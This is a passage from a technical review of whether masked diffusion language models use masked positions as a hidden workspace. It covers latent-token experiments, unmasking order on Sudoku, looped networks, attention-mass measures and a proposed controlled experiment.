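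The gap could also be an overestimate. A more restricted network may be harder to train for reasons unrelated to the standard model's method, and the published accuracies don't include the spread over repeated training runs. Cutting attention in a trained model avoids comparing two algorithms, but it may break a network that wasn't trained to work without that attention.

### Changing the number of latent tokens without retraining

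The semi-causal model allows a better-controlled comparison because the same weights can run with different numbers of latent tokens. A transformer gets a token's place in the sequence from its position signal, so reordering the input to a standard masked diffusion model changes nothing as long as each token keeps its signal. In the semi-causal model, the order of the masked positions determines which of them can read which others.

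Suppose a sequence has eight positions. Positions 1 to 3 are visible, and the target is position 4. If the input lists the masked positions as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, the target comes first and reads only the visible text and itself. If the input lists them as 5, 6, 4, 7, 8, the target also reads the hidden states at positions 5 and 6. It then has two latent tokens, while the text, weights and position signals are unchanged. To use $n$ latent tokens, the sampler picks $n$ other masked positions and puts them ahead of the target. He and colleagues call this *latent token modulation*.

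The number of latent tokens can vary without retraining because training already covers different numbers of them. Each training example puts its masked positions in a random order, and each position reads only the ones before it, so the first predicts its token without reading any others and the tenth reads nine.

An adaptive order complicates the procedure, because the sampler can select the target only after the model has computed its confidence at each candidate. He and colleagues therefore put the $n$ latent tokens first and the eight candidates after them. The first candidate reads only the $n$ latent tokens, but the eighth also reads the seven candidates before it. Even at $n=0$, the position the sampler fills may have used up to seven other masked positions, so using that setting as the baseline probably understates the effect of latent tokens.

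He and colleagues ran the test on Sudoku puzzles, Zebra, Countdown and the task of generating a valid Sudoku grid from nothing. Accuracy rose with the number of latent tokens in most settings. The weights stayed the same, so differences in training between two models can't explain the rise. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that the target uses what it reads at other masked positions than the comparison with the semi-independent model does.

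Results with the fewest latent tokens may still exaggerate the benefit. When half of a 1,024-token passage is masked, only about 2% of the masked positions have fewer than ten others ahead of them. A semi-causal model therefore gets little training in predicting a token with few or no latent tokens, which may partly explain its poor accuracy there. The semi-independent model always trains with none. On most tasks, its accuracy differed from the semi-causal model's at $n=0$, and the semi-causal model with all latent tokens differed from the standard model. He and colleagues attribute these gaps to differences in expressivity and training dynamics. Even with every latent token ahead of the target, a semi-causal model is more restricted than a standard one, because its latent tokens read each other in only one direction and its visible positions don't read them at all.

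### Ordinary text

For ordinary text, He and colleagues used a model that Sahoo and colleagues trained on OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. They measured generative perplexity, which is the perplexity a second language model assigns to text the first one generated. Lower values mean the text is more predictable to the second model. Because repetitive text can also score well, Sahoo and colleagues report the diversity of the samples too.

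A standard masked diffusion model scored 36.48 (lower is better) and took 752 seconds to generate its samples. Sahoo and colleagues' model took only 33 seconds but scored 48.86. Adding latent tokens to the faster model lowered its score from about 48 to about 40, closing roughly 70% of the gap, and nearly every increase in the number of latent tokens improved the score.

The gap between the two models is poor evidence about mask-to-mask attention. Sahoo et al. also restricted attention between visible positions, so that each one reads only those earlier in the shuffled order. This lets the model store and reuse its computation for tokens it has already written, but its perplexity bound on held-out text was worse, at 30.06 against 25.19 for the standard model. When they restricted attention only between masked positions, the model matched the standard one. They conclude that the restriction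 on visible positions causes the gap. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also attributes the worse perplexity to the sparser attention. He et al. acknowledge that this difference may explain some of the gap in generative perplexity.

The improvement from 48 to 40 happened within one model, so it doesn't have this flaw. But in this model, a visible token can't read the visible tokens that come later in the shuffled order, whereas every latent token can read all the visible tokens. The latent tokens may therefore help by combining information from the visible text, which visible positions could do themselves in a standard model. If so, the same number of latent tokens might help a standard model less.

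*Partition Generative Modeling* (Deschenaux, Tran and Gulcehre, 2025) removes masked positions from the network. It splits the tokens of each training text into two random groups and trains the network to predict each group from the other. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes hidden states only for visible tokens. In the second half, the decoder, each position being predicted reads the encoder's hidden states but not the other positions being predicted. Each prediction can therefore use only the computation at its own position and whatever the network can store at visible positions.

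At equal depth, perplexity was only about 4 to 6% worse without masked positions. After 200,000 training steps on OpenWebText, the model without them had a perplexity of 26.96, compared with 25.35 for a standard masked diffusion model with the same number of blocks. Adding four blocks to the original twelve lowered it to 25.10. On the One Billion Words benchmark, the model without masked positions reached 26.80 after a million steps, better than the standard model's 27.67. However, it was trained on two examples from each text instead of one, and a standard model also given two reached 25.72. The encoder-decoder design may account for part of the 4 to 6% gap, since it differs from a standard transformer in other ways too.

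These results suggest that predicting most words in ordinary text depends little on information from other masked positions, and that extra depth can make up for losing that information. They don't conflict with the larger change in generative perplexity that He and colleagues found. Perplexity on held-out text measures one prediction at a time, given correct surrounding text. During generation, the surrounding text includes the model's own earlier mistakes, so small differences can accumulate over 1,024 tokens.

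### Latent tokens in autoregressive models

An ordinary autoregressive model has no latent tokens, so He and colleagues added some by changing the architecture and the training. The input is the text so far, followed by mask tokens for everything still to come. Every position can read every other, and the network learns to predict all the masked tokens. During generation, the sampler writes only the next token and discards the other predictions. He and colleagues call this model AR-MTP (MTP stands for multi-token prediction). It is in effect a masked diffusion model that always works from left to right.

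| Task | Autoregressive | AR-MTP | Masked diffusion, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, from an empty grid | 27.4% | 78.3% | 40.5% |
| Sudoku puzzles | 5.5% | 53.6% | 12.1% |
| Zebra | 54.7% | 68.8% | 26.6% |
| Countdown | 2.6% | 8.6% | 17.9% |

AR-MTP beat the ordinary autoregressive model on all four tasks and beat masked diffusion with a random order on three. Masked diffusion with an adaptive order did best on every task and reached 86.4% on empty grids. From these results, He and colleagues argue that once the autoregressive model also has latent tokens, masked diffusion's advantage on such tasks comes mainly from its freedom to choose the order.

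The jump from 5.5% to 53.6% on Sudoku puzzles has another plausible cause, however. The puzzle precedes its solution in the input, and in an ordinary autoregressive model, the hidden state at an early clue can't depend on later clues. In AR-MTP, the position of each clue can read all the other clues before the model generates the first digit of the solution, which might help considerably even without latent tokens. This objection applies less to the result on empty grids, which have no clues. But even there, AR-MTP lets filled cells read later filled cells, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the latent tokens.

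### Extra positions with and without their own loss

A harder task allowed He and colleagues to separate the extra positions from their training. They generated Sudoku grids with 36 rows, 36 columns and 36 boxes of 6×6 cells, using the numbers 1 to 36. None of the models could reliably produce a valid grid of 1,296 cells, so He and colleagues measured how far each one fell short. For a row, column or box $u$, the error is

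$$\ell_u = 1-\frac{\text{number of different valid digits in } u}{36},$$

and the total is the sum over all 108 of them. A row with one repeated number and one missing number adds $1/36$. A perfect grid scores 0, and a grid that repeats the same number in every cell scores 105.

They then trained versions of AR-MTP with different window sizes. With a window of 8, the network processes only the next cell and the seven after it, so the target has seven latent tokens. Larger windows gave steadily better grids, and with a window of 128 the quality approached that of a masked diffusion model.

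For comparison, He and colleagues trained the same networks with a loss on the next cell only. The target could still read the other positions in the window, but those positions were no longer trained to predict their own digits. In this version, AR-NTP (for next-token prediction), larger windows made the grids worse. A network with a large window could in principle ignore the extra positions and do as well as one with a small window, so the decline suggests a failure of training.

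This suggests that blank positions become useful largely because the network is trained to predict something at each one. He and colleagues say that the extra positions in AR-NTP received no gradient signal, meaning no information about how to adjust their computation, but this is strictly true only of signal from their own predictions. The target could read the extra positions, so its loss could still affect what they computed. This indirect signal was apparently too weak to teach the network to use them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman had a similar difficulty when they trained on dots alone.

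The comparison leaves one ambiguity, because predicting more cells gives the network both a better source of hidden results and more to learn from. AR-MTP learns from up to 128 predictions in a single pass with a window of 128, but from no more than eight with a window of 8. All predictions share the same weights, so the extra training could improve the computation at the target's own position even if that computation never used the other positions. The amount of training signal clearly matters on this task. An ordinary autoregressive model, with no latent tokens, produced better grids than AR-MTP with a window of 8, which He and colleagues attribute to the ordinary model learning from every position in a single pass.

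In the semi-independent model, every masked position has its own loss, but the target can't read the others, and the model did worse than the standard model on puzzles. In AR-NTP, the target can read the other positions, but they have no loss of their own, and larger windows made the output worse. Together, these results suggest that masked positions help only when they have their own loss and the target can read them. But the two experiments used different tasks and filling orders, and no single experiment varied both conditions. Latent token modulation independently supports the need for the target to read the other positions, because it is applied after training and changes only what the target can read.

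He and colleagues spell out their comparison of latent tokens with written reasoning in terms of probabilities. Let $Q$ be the visible text, $A$ the target token and $R$ the tokens at the other blanks. Then

$$P(A\mid Q)=\sum_R P(R\mid Q)\,P(A\mid R,Q).$$

The left side may be hard to compute directly, while each factor on the right may be easier. A written chain of thought fixes one $R$ before the answer. Latent tokens could instead represent many possibilities for the other blanks at once, and the prediction for the target could depend on all of them.

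However, the loss trains each blank to predict only its own token. If two blanks must hold a 1 and a 2 in either order, the best separate predictions don't record that the digits must differ. The sum over $R$ needs probabilities for whole combinations of tokens, but the loss doesn't directly require any hidden state to represent them. Separate predictions are still useful in Sudoku, where knowing the candidates for one cell often rules out digits in another. They would be less useful on a task where the important intermediate result never appears as a token in the answer.

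The AR-NTP result also suggests that appending masks to a one-word answer would do little good by itself. A designer would probably have to give the added positions something useful to predict.

### Why the puzzle-trained Sudoku model gained little

One result doesn't fit the general pattern. He et al. trained one semi-causal model on pairs of Sudoku puzzles and their solutions, and another on complete grids with no separate puzzle, then tested both on solving puzzles. The model trained on complete grids improved with more latent tokens, while the one trained on puzzle-solution pairs showed no strong trend.

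He and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the distribution of the training data, and leave to future work the question of when latent tokens help. One dataset has 1.8 million puzzle-solution pairs and the other has 100,000 complete grids. The model trained on complete grids was also larger, with 46.4 million parameters instead of 21.5 million, and went through its data 100 times instead of 20. Any of these differences could have affected how the models learned to solve puzzles.

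The input format may also be a reason, although He and colleagues neither propose nor test this. The model trained on pairs receives the whole puzzle as 81 visible tokens, with a marker for each empty cell, followed by a separator and the 81 cells of the solution. Each blank in the solution therefore has a visible counterpart in the puzzle. Visible positions can read one another, so the network could work out candidate digits for an empty cell in the hidden state at its marker. The target could read the candidates there, which would leave little for latent tokens to add. The model trained on complete grids receives the clues in the grid itself, so its only positions for the unknown cells are the masked ones.

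Larger models can apparently use positions without content of their own for this purpose. *Diffusion LLMs can think EoS-by-EoS* replaced the hidden states at end-of-sequence tokens with those from an altered version of the problem, and this often changed the model's output to fit the altered version.

The main Sudoku comparison used the same puzzle-solution format, so if the conjecture is right, the semi-independent model could have used the markers as a workspace there too. This might be why it kept so much of its accuracy. If so, the gap between it and the standard model understates how much masked positions help when the input contains no copy of the puzzle.

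However, the markers stay visible, so ordinary puzzle training doesn't require them to predict the missing digits, and the AR-NTP result suggests that positions without a loss of their own tend not to become useful. The indirect signal reaching the markers would be stronger than in AR-NTP, which had a loss on only one cell per pass, whereas every masked cell in a Sudoku solution contributes to the loss and could benefit from the same marker. The semi-independent model lost a great deal of accuracy on Zebra puzzles, even though their clues contain many visible tokens. But those clues don't provide one visible position for each unknown, so they may be a less convenient place to store candidates.

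A researcher could test the conjecture by training two semi-causal models of the same size on the same puzzles. The first model would receive a separate copy of the puzzle, while the second would have the clues placed in the solution grid. If the copy serves as a workspace, latent tokens should help the second model much more than the first.

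## Constraint puzzles with a fixed unmasking order

The standard model in He and colleagues' study solved far more Sudoku puzzles when the sampler filled the most confident cells first than when the order was random. A high puzzle score may therefore mean only that the sampler put off every hard prediction until it had become easy, so it is weak evidence of what the network can work out within one denoising step. Fixing the order in advance prevents the sampler from doing this. Lee and colleagues fixed the order in a Sudoku test of a looped network, but their test can't distinguish a workspace at masked positions from extra computation at the target's own position.

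### Why some blanks are much harder than others

How hard a blank is to fill depends on what is already visible around it. *Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a route-finding task. The input lists the edges of a small graph in shuffled order, then a start node and a goal node, and the model has to write out the path between them. A false path branches off from the correct one. The planning distance is how far past the fork the model has to look to tell the correct branch from the false one. Ye and colleagues trained three-layer transformers with about 6 million parameters on 50,000 examples. The autoregressive model chose correctly at planning distances of 0 and 1 but did barely better than guessing at longer distances, while the diffusion model chose correctly at every distance.

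The fork is hard only while the rest of the path is blank. Once the sampler has filled the next few edges, the model can pick the branch that connects to them. In line with this, Ye and colleagues found that the diffusion model's loss at a fork with a planning distance of 3 was much lower when less of the sequence was masked.

Ye and colleagues also measured the loss at the fork with everything after it masked, so that the diffusion model had the same visible text as the autoregressive one. The diffusion model's loss was still lower. It may have used the later masked positions as a workspace, computing the rest of the path there and drawing on the results at the target position. They offer another explanation, that the diffusion model learned the hard prediction by training on many easier versions of it. The input layout could also explain the result, because the goal comes after the edges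 and only the diffusion model can use it when computing the hidden states at the edges.

For their main experiments, Ye and colleagues gave difficult tokens more weight in the training loss and used a sampler that fills easy positions first. Their diffusion model solved 100% of the Sudoku puzzles, while an autoregressive model solved 20.7%.

### One network, three Sudoku scores

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, measured the effect of the order directly by running the same trained network with three samplers. The first picks blanks at random. The second picks the blank whose most likely token has the highest probability. The third picks the blank with the largest margin, meaning the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely tokens:

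$$\text{margin}_i = p_\theta(x^i=j_1\mid x_t)-p_\theta(x^i=j_2\mid x_t).$$

Suppose one cell has a 50% chance of being a 4 and a 50% chance of being a 7. Another cell has a 45% chance of being a 2, with the rest spread evenly over the other eight digits. The highest-probability rule fills the first cell, so it has to choose arbitrarily between 4 and 7. The margin rule fills the second cell, because the gap between the top two probabilities is about 0.38 there and 0 in the first.

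| Model and order | Sudoku | Zebra | Harder Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random | 6.88% | 76.9% | 3.62% |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability | 18.51% | 98.5% | 9.44% |
| Masked diffusion, largest margin | 89.49% | 98.3% | 49.88% |
| Autoregressive, no order information | 9.73% | 80.31% | – |
| Autoregressive, trained on a solving order | 87.18% | 91.17% | 32.57% |

The diffusion network for Sudoku had only 6 million parameters, and its score rose from 6.88% to 89.49% without further training. If a puzzle has 50 blanks and errors are independent, the error rate per blank fell from about 5.2% to 0.2%. Kim and colleagues' random sampler can fill several cells in one step, which may explain some of the failures under random order, but He and colleagues found a similar gap when filling one cell at a time.

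With perfect predictions, the order would make no difference. For any order $\pi$, the probability of a complete grid is

$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}p\left(x^{\pi(i)}\mid x^{\pi(1)},\dots,x^{\pi(i-1)}\right),$$

and the product is the same whichever order we choose. A proper Sudoku has a single solution, so the clues alone determine every cell, and a perfect predictor would be certain of all of them at the first step. The gap between the samplers therefore reflects how often this network fails on cells that the margin rule leaves for later.

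Autoregressive models, which have no masked positions, also solve far more puzzles when they are trained with a suitable solving order. Kim and colleagues compared two such models with 42 million parameters each. The one trained without information about the order solved 9.73% of the puzzles, and the one trained on examples in a suitable order solved 87.18%. A similar improvement in a diffusion model is therefore not evidence of a workspace at its masked positions.

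With an adaptive order, the sampler compares the network's predictions at many blanks to decide where to write next. Changing the prediction at a blank that stays masked could therefore change the order and, through it, the final grid. This influence runs through the sampler between steps, so it isn't workspace use, but researchers can mistake it for workspace use if they don't fix the order.

Scores also depend on puzzle difficulty. Kim and colleagues' training set contains only puzzles that seven fixed strategies can solve without trial and error. Their harder test set contains puzzles that need another strategy, or search. They note that a 6-million-parameter model using the highest-probability rule scored 100% in Ye and colleagues' work but 18.51% in their own experiments, and infer that the earlier puzzles were considerably easier. Ye and colleagues also used a different training loss,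 which may have contributed to the gap.

The 49.88% on harder puzzles is more interesting for the workspace question. Each of these puzzles reaches a point where none of the seven strategies applies, but the sampler still has to fill a cell. The network may have carried out a longer deduction within a single step, or it may have guessed. If a puzzle required only one choice between two digits, guessing would solve it half the time. Kim and colleagues don't grade the puzzles by how many such choices each one needs.

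### Predictions that no workspace could rescue

Fixing the order can also make the task too hard. Kim and colleagues prove, assuming an unproved conjecture from statistical physics, that random masking sometimes creates prediction problems that no efficient algorithm can solve. Their examples are sequences in which some tokens are random and the others are simple functions of them. For instance, some tokens might give each node of a graph one of five colours, while the others record whether particular pairs of nodes have different colours. The comparisons are easy to work out from the colours, but if the colours are masked and only some of the comparisons are visible, the model has to recover the colouring from those comparisons.

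When the visible comparisons link each node to about 13.2 to 16 others on average, the conjecture implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can recover the colours as well as an unlimited search could. A transformer pass over polynomially many positions runs in polynomial time, so reading other masked positions would not help. Autoregressive training avoids the problem if the colours come first in the sequence.

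These results describe how difficulty grows with problem size, so they don't apply directly to a 9×9 grid. But small networks have a similar practical limit. If a fixed order requires predictions far beyond what the network can learn, the network will fail with or without mask-to-mask attention, and the experiment will show no difference even if masked positions are useful on easier puzzles.

### How current models order their output

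Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, evaluated eight masked diffusion models, the largest with 100 billion parameters, on 58 benchmarks. They measured the order with Kendall's $\tau$, which compares every pair of tokens in the output:

$$\tau=\frac{\mathcal{C}-\mathcal{D}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of pairs that the sampler filled in reading order, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the number it filled in reverse. $\tau$ is 1 for strict left-to-right writing and about 0 for a random order. For the 100-billion-parameter LLaDA2-flash, $\tau$ was above 0.8 within blocks of text on mathematics, reasoning and coding tasks. If no two tokens were filled in the same step, that would mean at least 90% of pairs were in reading order. So a model that can choose its own order still stays fairly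 close to a fixed order on much of its ordinary output.

Zhong, Gu and colleagues say that diffusion models solve Sudoku by filling the easier blanks first and then using them to settle the rest. This is plausible, but they tested only two diffusion models on Sudoku and reported only how many puzzles each one solved, not the order in which it filled the cells. Recording the step at which the sampler fills each cell and comparing it with a rating of that cell's difficulty would settle the question.

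LLaDA2-flash also has less freedom than a standard masked diffusion model. It generates text in blocks from left to right and can choose the order only within the current block. Its usual block sizes start at 32 tokens. A written Sudoku grid has 81 digits plus brackets and commas, so it probably spans several blocks, in which case the model can't fill in the last row before a difficult first row.

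Without any puzzle training, LLaDA2-flash solved 78 of 100 test puzzles. Qwen3-Next, an autoregressive model with 80 billion parameters, solved 63 when prompted to output the grid directly and write no reasoning. An autoregressive model has to fill the first row before the second and has no masked positions to read, so it must have solved those 63 puzzles through computation at the position of the next token and at visible positions, including those of the puzzle in the prompt. A large enough network can therefore solve many Sudokus in a fixed order without using masked positions as a workspace. The puzzles may have been fairly easy, since the example that Zhong, Gu and colleagues print has 40 of its 81 cells filled in.

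### A looped network with a random loop count

Lee and colleagues built their network to do a variable amount of computation within each denoising step. Their main model for web text has 12 blocks. The first block runs once, the second and third run as a pair $S$ times in a row, and the remaining nine run once each. $S$ is the loop count. A step therefore applies

$$10+2S$$

blocks, which is 12 at one loop and 34 at twelve loops, with the same number of parameters. Looping early-middle blocks worked best, and looping those near the input or the output made predictions worse.

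During training, the loop count is drawn uniformly at random up to a maximum, which teaches one set of weights to produce usable predictions after any number of loops. A researcher can then choose the loop count at test time, so the comparison needs only one trained model, as with latent token modulation.

For Sudoku, Lee and colleagues reduced the network to a single block with hidden states of 384 numbers and 12 attention heads. They trained an unlooped version and a looped version with up to six loops on 100,000 puzzles, for up to 100 passes over the data. They tested both on 1,000 puzzles, using a sampler that always fills the cells from left to right. The sampler can't postpone a hard cell, so a higher score with more loops has to come from the extra computation within each step.

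With a single block, results computed at the other masked positions are not available to the target until the second loop, which makes one loop a particularly clean baseline.

The unlooped model solved 109 of 1,000 puzzles (10.9%), and the looped model at one loop solved 106 (10.6%). This difference is well within chance, so training with a random loop count reduced accuracy at one loop little or not at all. One round of attention is evidently enough for some puzzles, even in a fixed order, but not for most.

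Lee and colleagues illustrate the effect of further loops with one puzzle. The predictions have 24 wrong cells at one loop, 7 at two, and none at three. They suggest that the first loop produces digits that fit locally but conflict elsewhere in the grid, and that later loops correct them through interactions among the masked positions.

This is a single example, and they don't say how they chose it. They describe measuring the solve rate at different loop counts, but they report no rate over the 1,000 puzzles for any loop count above one. The typical benefit could be much smaller than the example suggests. It is also unclear whether the 24 errors are in a finished grid or in the predictions from one pass. In a finished grid, one wrong early digit could have caused many of the other errors, and the drop from 24 errors to none might come from getting a single early cell right.

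Even so, the example counts against shallow prediction as an explanation for this puzzle, because only the amount of computation changed. The weights, clues and unmasking order stayed the same.

### Grade-school mathematics

Lee and colleagues also tested looping on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They trained 125-million-parameter models with 14 blocks on 11.8 million similar problems with solutions written as Python programs. The looped version again repeated the second and third blocks, up to eight times in training. At 16 loops, twice the training maximum, it beat an unlooped 14-block model by 8.5 points when the sampler filled two tokens per step and by 8.1 points when the sampler filled three.

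In a more demanding comparison, the looped model beat an unlooped model with 21 blocks by 2.7 points at 8 loops and by 3.4 points at 16. Lee and colleagues conclude that reusing a block is more effective than adding new ones, and that depth alone can't explain the gain.

However, the two models use the same computation per training step but differ in depth at test time. With $S$ loops, the looped model applies $12+2S$ blocks. It averages 4.5 loops in training, which gives 21 blocks, the same as the unlooped model. At test time, it applies 28 blocks with 8 loops, a third more than the unlooped model, and 44 with 16 loops, more than twice as many. Four loops would be the closest match, with 20 blocks, but Lee and colleagues report the margin over the unlooped model only for 8 and 16. The result supports looping as an efficient use of training compute, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage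 comes from running more blocks before each prediction.

On GSM8K, the sampler filled the two or three positions with the highest probabilities, so the unmasking order depended on the network's confidence. Looping could therefore have raised the scores by improving the confidence estimates, and with them the choice of which positions to fill next, without changing how masked positions use one another. The Sudoku test excludes this possibility because its unmasking order is fixed.

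### What else changes when the network loops

Each loop updates every position in the sequence. When Lee and colleagues go from one loop to three, the other masked positions can compute results that the target can use. But the target's own hidden state also gets two more rounds of attention to the clues and two more feedforward steps, and the visible positions can compute results and pass them on too. All three become possible at the second loop, so any of them could explain a better prediction at the third.

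Computation at the target's own position is a serious alternative explanation, because Sudoku deductions can often be done this way. The target's hidden state could rule out some digits in the first loop, use the remaining candidates to decide which clues to read in the second, and reach the answer in the third. This would produce the same gain as in the illustrated puzzle. Lee and colleagues' clique construction proves that masked positions can be useful as storage, but it doesn't show which method this trained network used.

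Their web-text results don't separate the routes either. Extra loops reduced the prediction error most at intermediate masking rates, and less when nearly everything or almost nothing was masked. A workspace would produce this pattern, since it needs some visible text to work from and some masked positions to work in. But own-position computation would produce it too. With most of the text visible, the first loop probably suffices, and with hardly any visible, there is little for further loops to process. (Lee and colleagues also measured attention between masked positions at different loop counts, and describe that evidence as not causal.)

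### A two-by-two test

The missing control is a looped network whose masked positions can't attend to one another. A researcher could train the one-block Sudoku network with and without mask-to-mask attention, then run each version at one loop and at six. In all four conditions, visible positions should attend only to other visible positions, so that masked positions can't exchange information through them. The two versions would then differ only in mask-to-mask attention, whereas He and colleagues' comparison with the semi-independent model changed more than that.

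The puzzles need a grade for the number of dependent deductions. One way to assign it is to run a simple solver in rounds. In each round, the solver fills every cell that its rules settle from the grid as it stands, and a cell's grade is the round in which the solver fills it. The first row of the example puzzle that Zhong, Gu and colleagues print is a good illustration:

```
 .  .  .  |  2  3  4  |  5  9  7
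```

The row lacks a 1, a 6 and an 8. Column 3 already has a 1 and a 6, so the third cell must be 8. Column 1 has a 1, which leaves 6 and 8 for the first cell, so it must be 6 once the solver has placed the 8. If the solver's only rule is to fill a cell that has one candidate left, the first cell has grade 2. But columns 2 and 3 both contain a 6, so the first cell is the only place in the row where a 6 can go. A solver that also looks for digits with only one possible place fills it in the first round. The grades thus depend on the list of rules, and a network may have learned other rules. One check is whether accuracy at one loop drops as the grade rises, as it should if the grades reflect difficulty for the network.

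The best test would score one chosen blank after a single pass over the original puzzle, before the sampler fills any cells. Left-to-right order still lets the text act as a workspace, because most of the grid is visible by the time the sampler reaches the last row. A single pass avoids this and also prevents an early mistake from affecting later cells.

On cells of grade 1, accuracy should be high in all four conditions whichever explanation is right. On cells that need several dependent deductions, the predictions differ:

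| Explanation | 1 loop, with mask-to-mask attention | 1 loop, without | 6 loops, with | 6 loops, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow prediction | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Own-position computation | Low | Low | High | High |
| Workspace at masked positions | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Workspace at visible positions | Low | Low | High | High |

If the network can only make shallow predictions, additional loops change nothing. If the target position computes its prediction in its own hidden state, loops help just as much without mask-to-mask attention. If the target depends on results computed at other masked positions, loops help only when it can attend to those positions.

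At one loop, every explanation predicts the same accuracy with and without the attention, because other masked positions have no results to offer yet. Any difference there must have another cause, such as one version being harder to train. Subtracting it gives a measure of workspace use at grade $d$:

$$I(d)=\left[a_{6}^{\text{with}}(d)-a_{6}^{\text{without}}(d)\right]-\left[a_{1}^{\text{with}}(d)-a_{1}^{\text{without}}(d)\right],$$

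where $a_S$ is the accuracy at $S$ loops. Only a workspace at masked positions predicts that $I(d)$ will be clearly above zero. It should be close to zero at grade 1 and rise with the number of deductions, until the cells become too hard for any version. A network that uses both its own position and others would fall in between, with some benefit from looping even without mask-to-mask attention and a larger one with it.

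The number of cells involved probably matters as well as the number of rounds. A chain of four deductions may pass through just three other blanks in sequence, which a single hidden state could track. Another cell with the same grade may depend on fifteen blanks, several of them in the same round. The target would then have to hold many partial results at once, so masked positions should help most in such cases. Grading cells by both numbers would make the test more sensitive.

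The table's predictions are the same whether the computation happens at the target's own position or in a workspace at visible positions. A further pair of conditions could distinguish these cases by letting each visible position attend only to itself. The target could still read every clue and process the clues over six loops, but visible positions could not combine them. If accuracy stayed high without mask-to-mask attention, the computation would have to happen at the target's own position.

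A result near zero would be harder to interpret than a positive one, because the network trained without mask-to-mask attention may have learned a substitute for a workspace that the other network still uses. Training one network with mask-to-mask attention switched on for a random half of the examples would allow the same weights to be used in all four conditions, much as training with a random loop count allows the same weights to be used at different depths. But the network could still learn a separate method for each setting.

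A test like this would need more than 1,000 puzzles. At accuracies near 50%, with a separate set of 1,000 puzzles for each condition, $I$ would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. Splitting each set into five grades would raise that to about 7 points per grade. With 10,000 puzzles per grade and condition, the standard error would fall to 1 point, and using the same puzzles for all four conditions would usually reduce it further. Results also vary between training runs, so each version should be trained from several random starting points.

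The published results cover only parts of the design. Lee et al. used mask-to-mask attention throughout their Sudoku model, but they reported a solve rate only for one loop and showed a single puzzle at higher loop counts. He et al. compared networks with and without mask-to-mask attention, but on Sudoku they did so only at a depth of six separate blocks. Their standard model did better than the other in a random unmasking order, which is the direction workspace use predicts at high depth. They didn't repeat the comparison with a single block as a baseline, and they didn't grade the puzzles.

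## Attention between masked positions

Comparing looped networks trained with and without mask-to-mask attention would help separate the explanations, but it requires new training runs. Attention weights are far easier to obtain because a trained model computes them at every pass. A target can use results from other masked positions only if it attends to those positions, or to visible positions that have attended to them. Attention weights can therefore show where information could pass between positions, but not whether that information changes the prediction.

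### Attention mass and its chance baseline

Each block runs several attention operations side by side, called heads. In one head, position $i$ gives every position $j$ a weight $w_{ij}$, and the weights from $i$ sum to 1. The mask-to-mask attention mass is the share of their attention that masked positions give to masked positions. With $M$ as the set of masked positions, it is

$$a=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\sum_{j\in M}w_{ij},$$

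averaged over heads and inputs.

Suppose 512 of 1,024 tokens are masked. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each position 1/1,024 of the total, so the masked positions together receive 0.5. At a masking rate of 90%, they would receive 0.9 from the same head. The attention mass on masked positions therefore means little unless we compare it with the masking rate.

This baseline doesn't require attention to be spread evenly. Under random masking at $t=0.5$, a head that always attends to the previous token will attend to a mask about half the time, as will any head whose weights depend only on position. The baseline fails during ordinary generation, when a sampler works roughly from left to right and the remaining masks are grouped at the end. Almost every masked position then comes right after another, so a previous-token head's attention mass on masks is close to 1 even if it has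 no preference for them.

A ratio of odds makes different masking rates comparable:

$$\frac{a/(1-a)}{t/(1-t)}.$$

It equals 1 at chance. An attention mass of 0.6 gives 1.5 at $t=0.5$ but only about 0.17 at $t=0.9$, where masked positions attend to each other much less than they would by chance.

The measure also counts a masked position's attention to itself. That attention belongs to own-position computation, so a test for a workspace should exclude it.

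### Attention and masking rate in the looped model

Lee and colleagues measured this mass in their looped model trained on OpenWebText. They masked half the tokens, varied the loop count, and recorded the attention in the two looped blocks. In both blocks, the mass rose with the loop count up to about 12 loops, the maximum used in training, and stayed level at higher counts.

The masking rate was the same at every loop count, so a change in baseline can't explain the rise. But the discussion only compares the loop counts with one another, not with the chance level of 0.5, and a rise from below chance to chance would mean something different from a rise to above chance.

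Lee and colleagues read the trend as a sign that later loops put more emphasis on interactions among masked positions, and say that it isn't causal evidence. The trend fits workspace use, since the other masked positions hold more computed results after several loops than after one. It also fits the more mundane explanation that attention weights have to sum to 1, so once a masked position has extracted the useful information from the visible text, the leftover weight may go to other masked positions.

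Extra loops reduced the loss most at intermediate masking rates, and adding more loops made this peak reduction larger, with diminishing returns. Lee and colleagues used this result to reduce computation by stopping the loops once the hidden states change by less than 10% from one loop to the next. With this rule, the model averaged about five loops instead of 12, while its generative perplexity worsened only from 38.53 to 39.11 and its average accuracy on nine benchmarks fell from 41.4% to 41.3%. The model used the most loops at intermediate masking rates, so hidden states take longest to settle there. Lee and colleagues report the attention mass only at $t=0.5$, so their results don't show whether it also peaks, relative to its baseline, at the masking rates where looping helps most.

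### Attention sinks

In most transformers, a few positions receive far more attention than their content seems to justify. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats the usual explanation for these attention sinks, which comes from work on autoregressive models. A position's attention weights must sum to one even when it has no strong match, so the surplus goes to a position that every other position can attend to. In autoregressive models this is usually the first token.

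*Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi et al., 2025) looked for sinks in the masked diffusion models LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and MMaDA-8B. A position counted as a sink in a given head and denoising step if the average attention it received exceeded the other positions' average by a set threshold. Most sinks in LLaDA and Dream moved or vanished as generation went on, while MMaDA's mostly stayed in place. LLaDA's sinks tended to form on punctuation, whitespace and end-of-sequence tokens. Dream's often started at the rightmost masked position and moved left as the sampler filled in masked positions.

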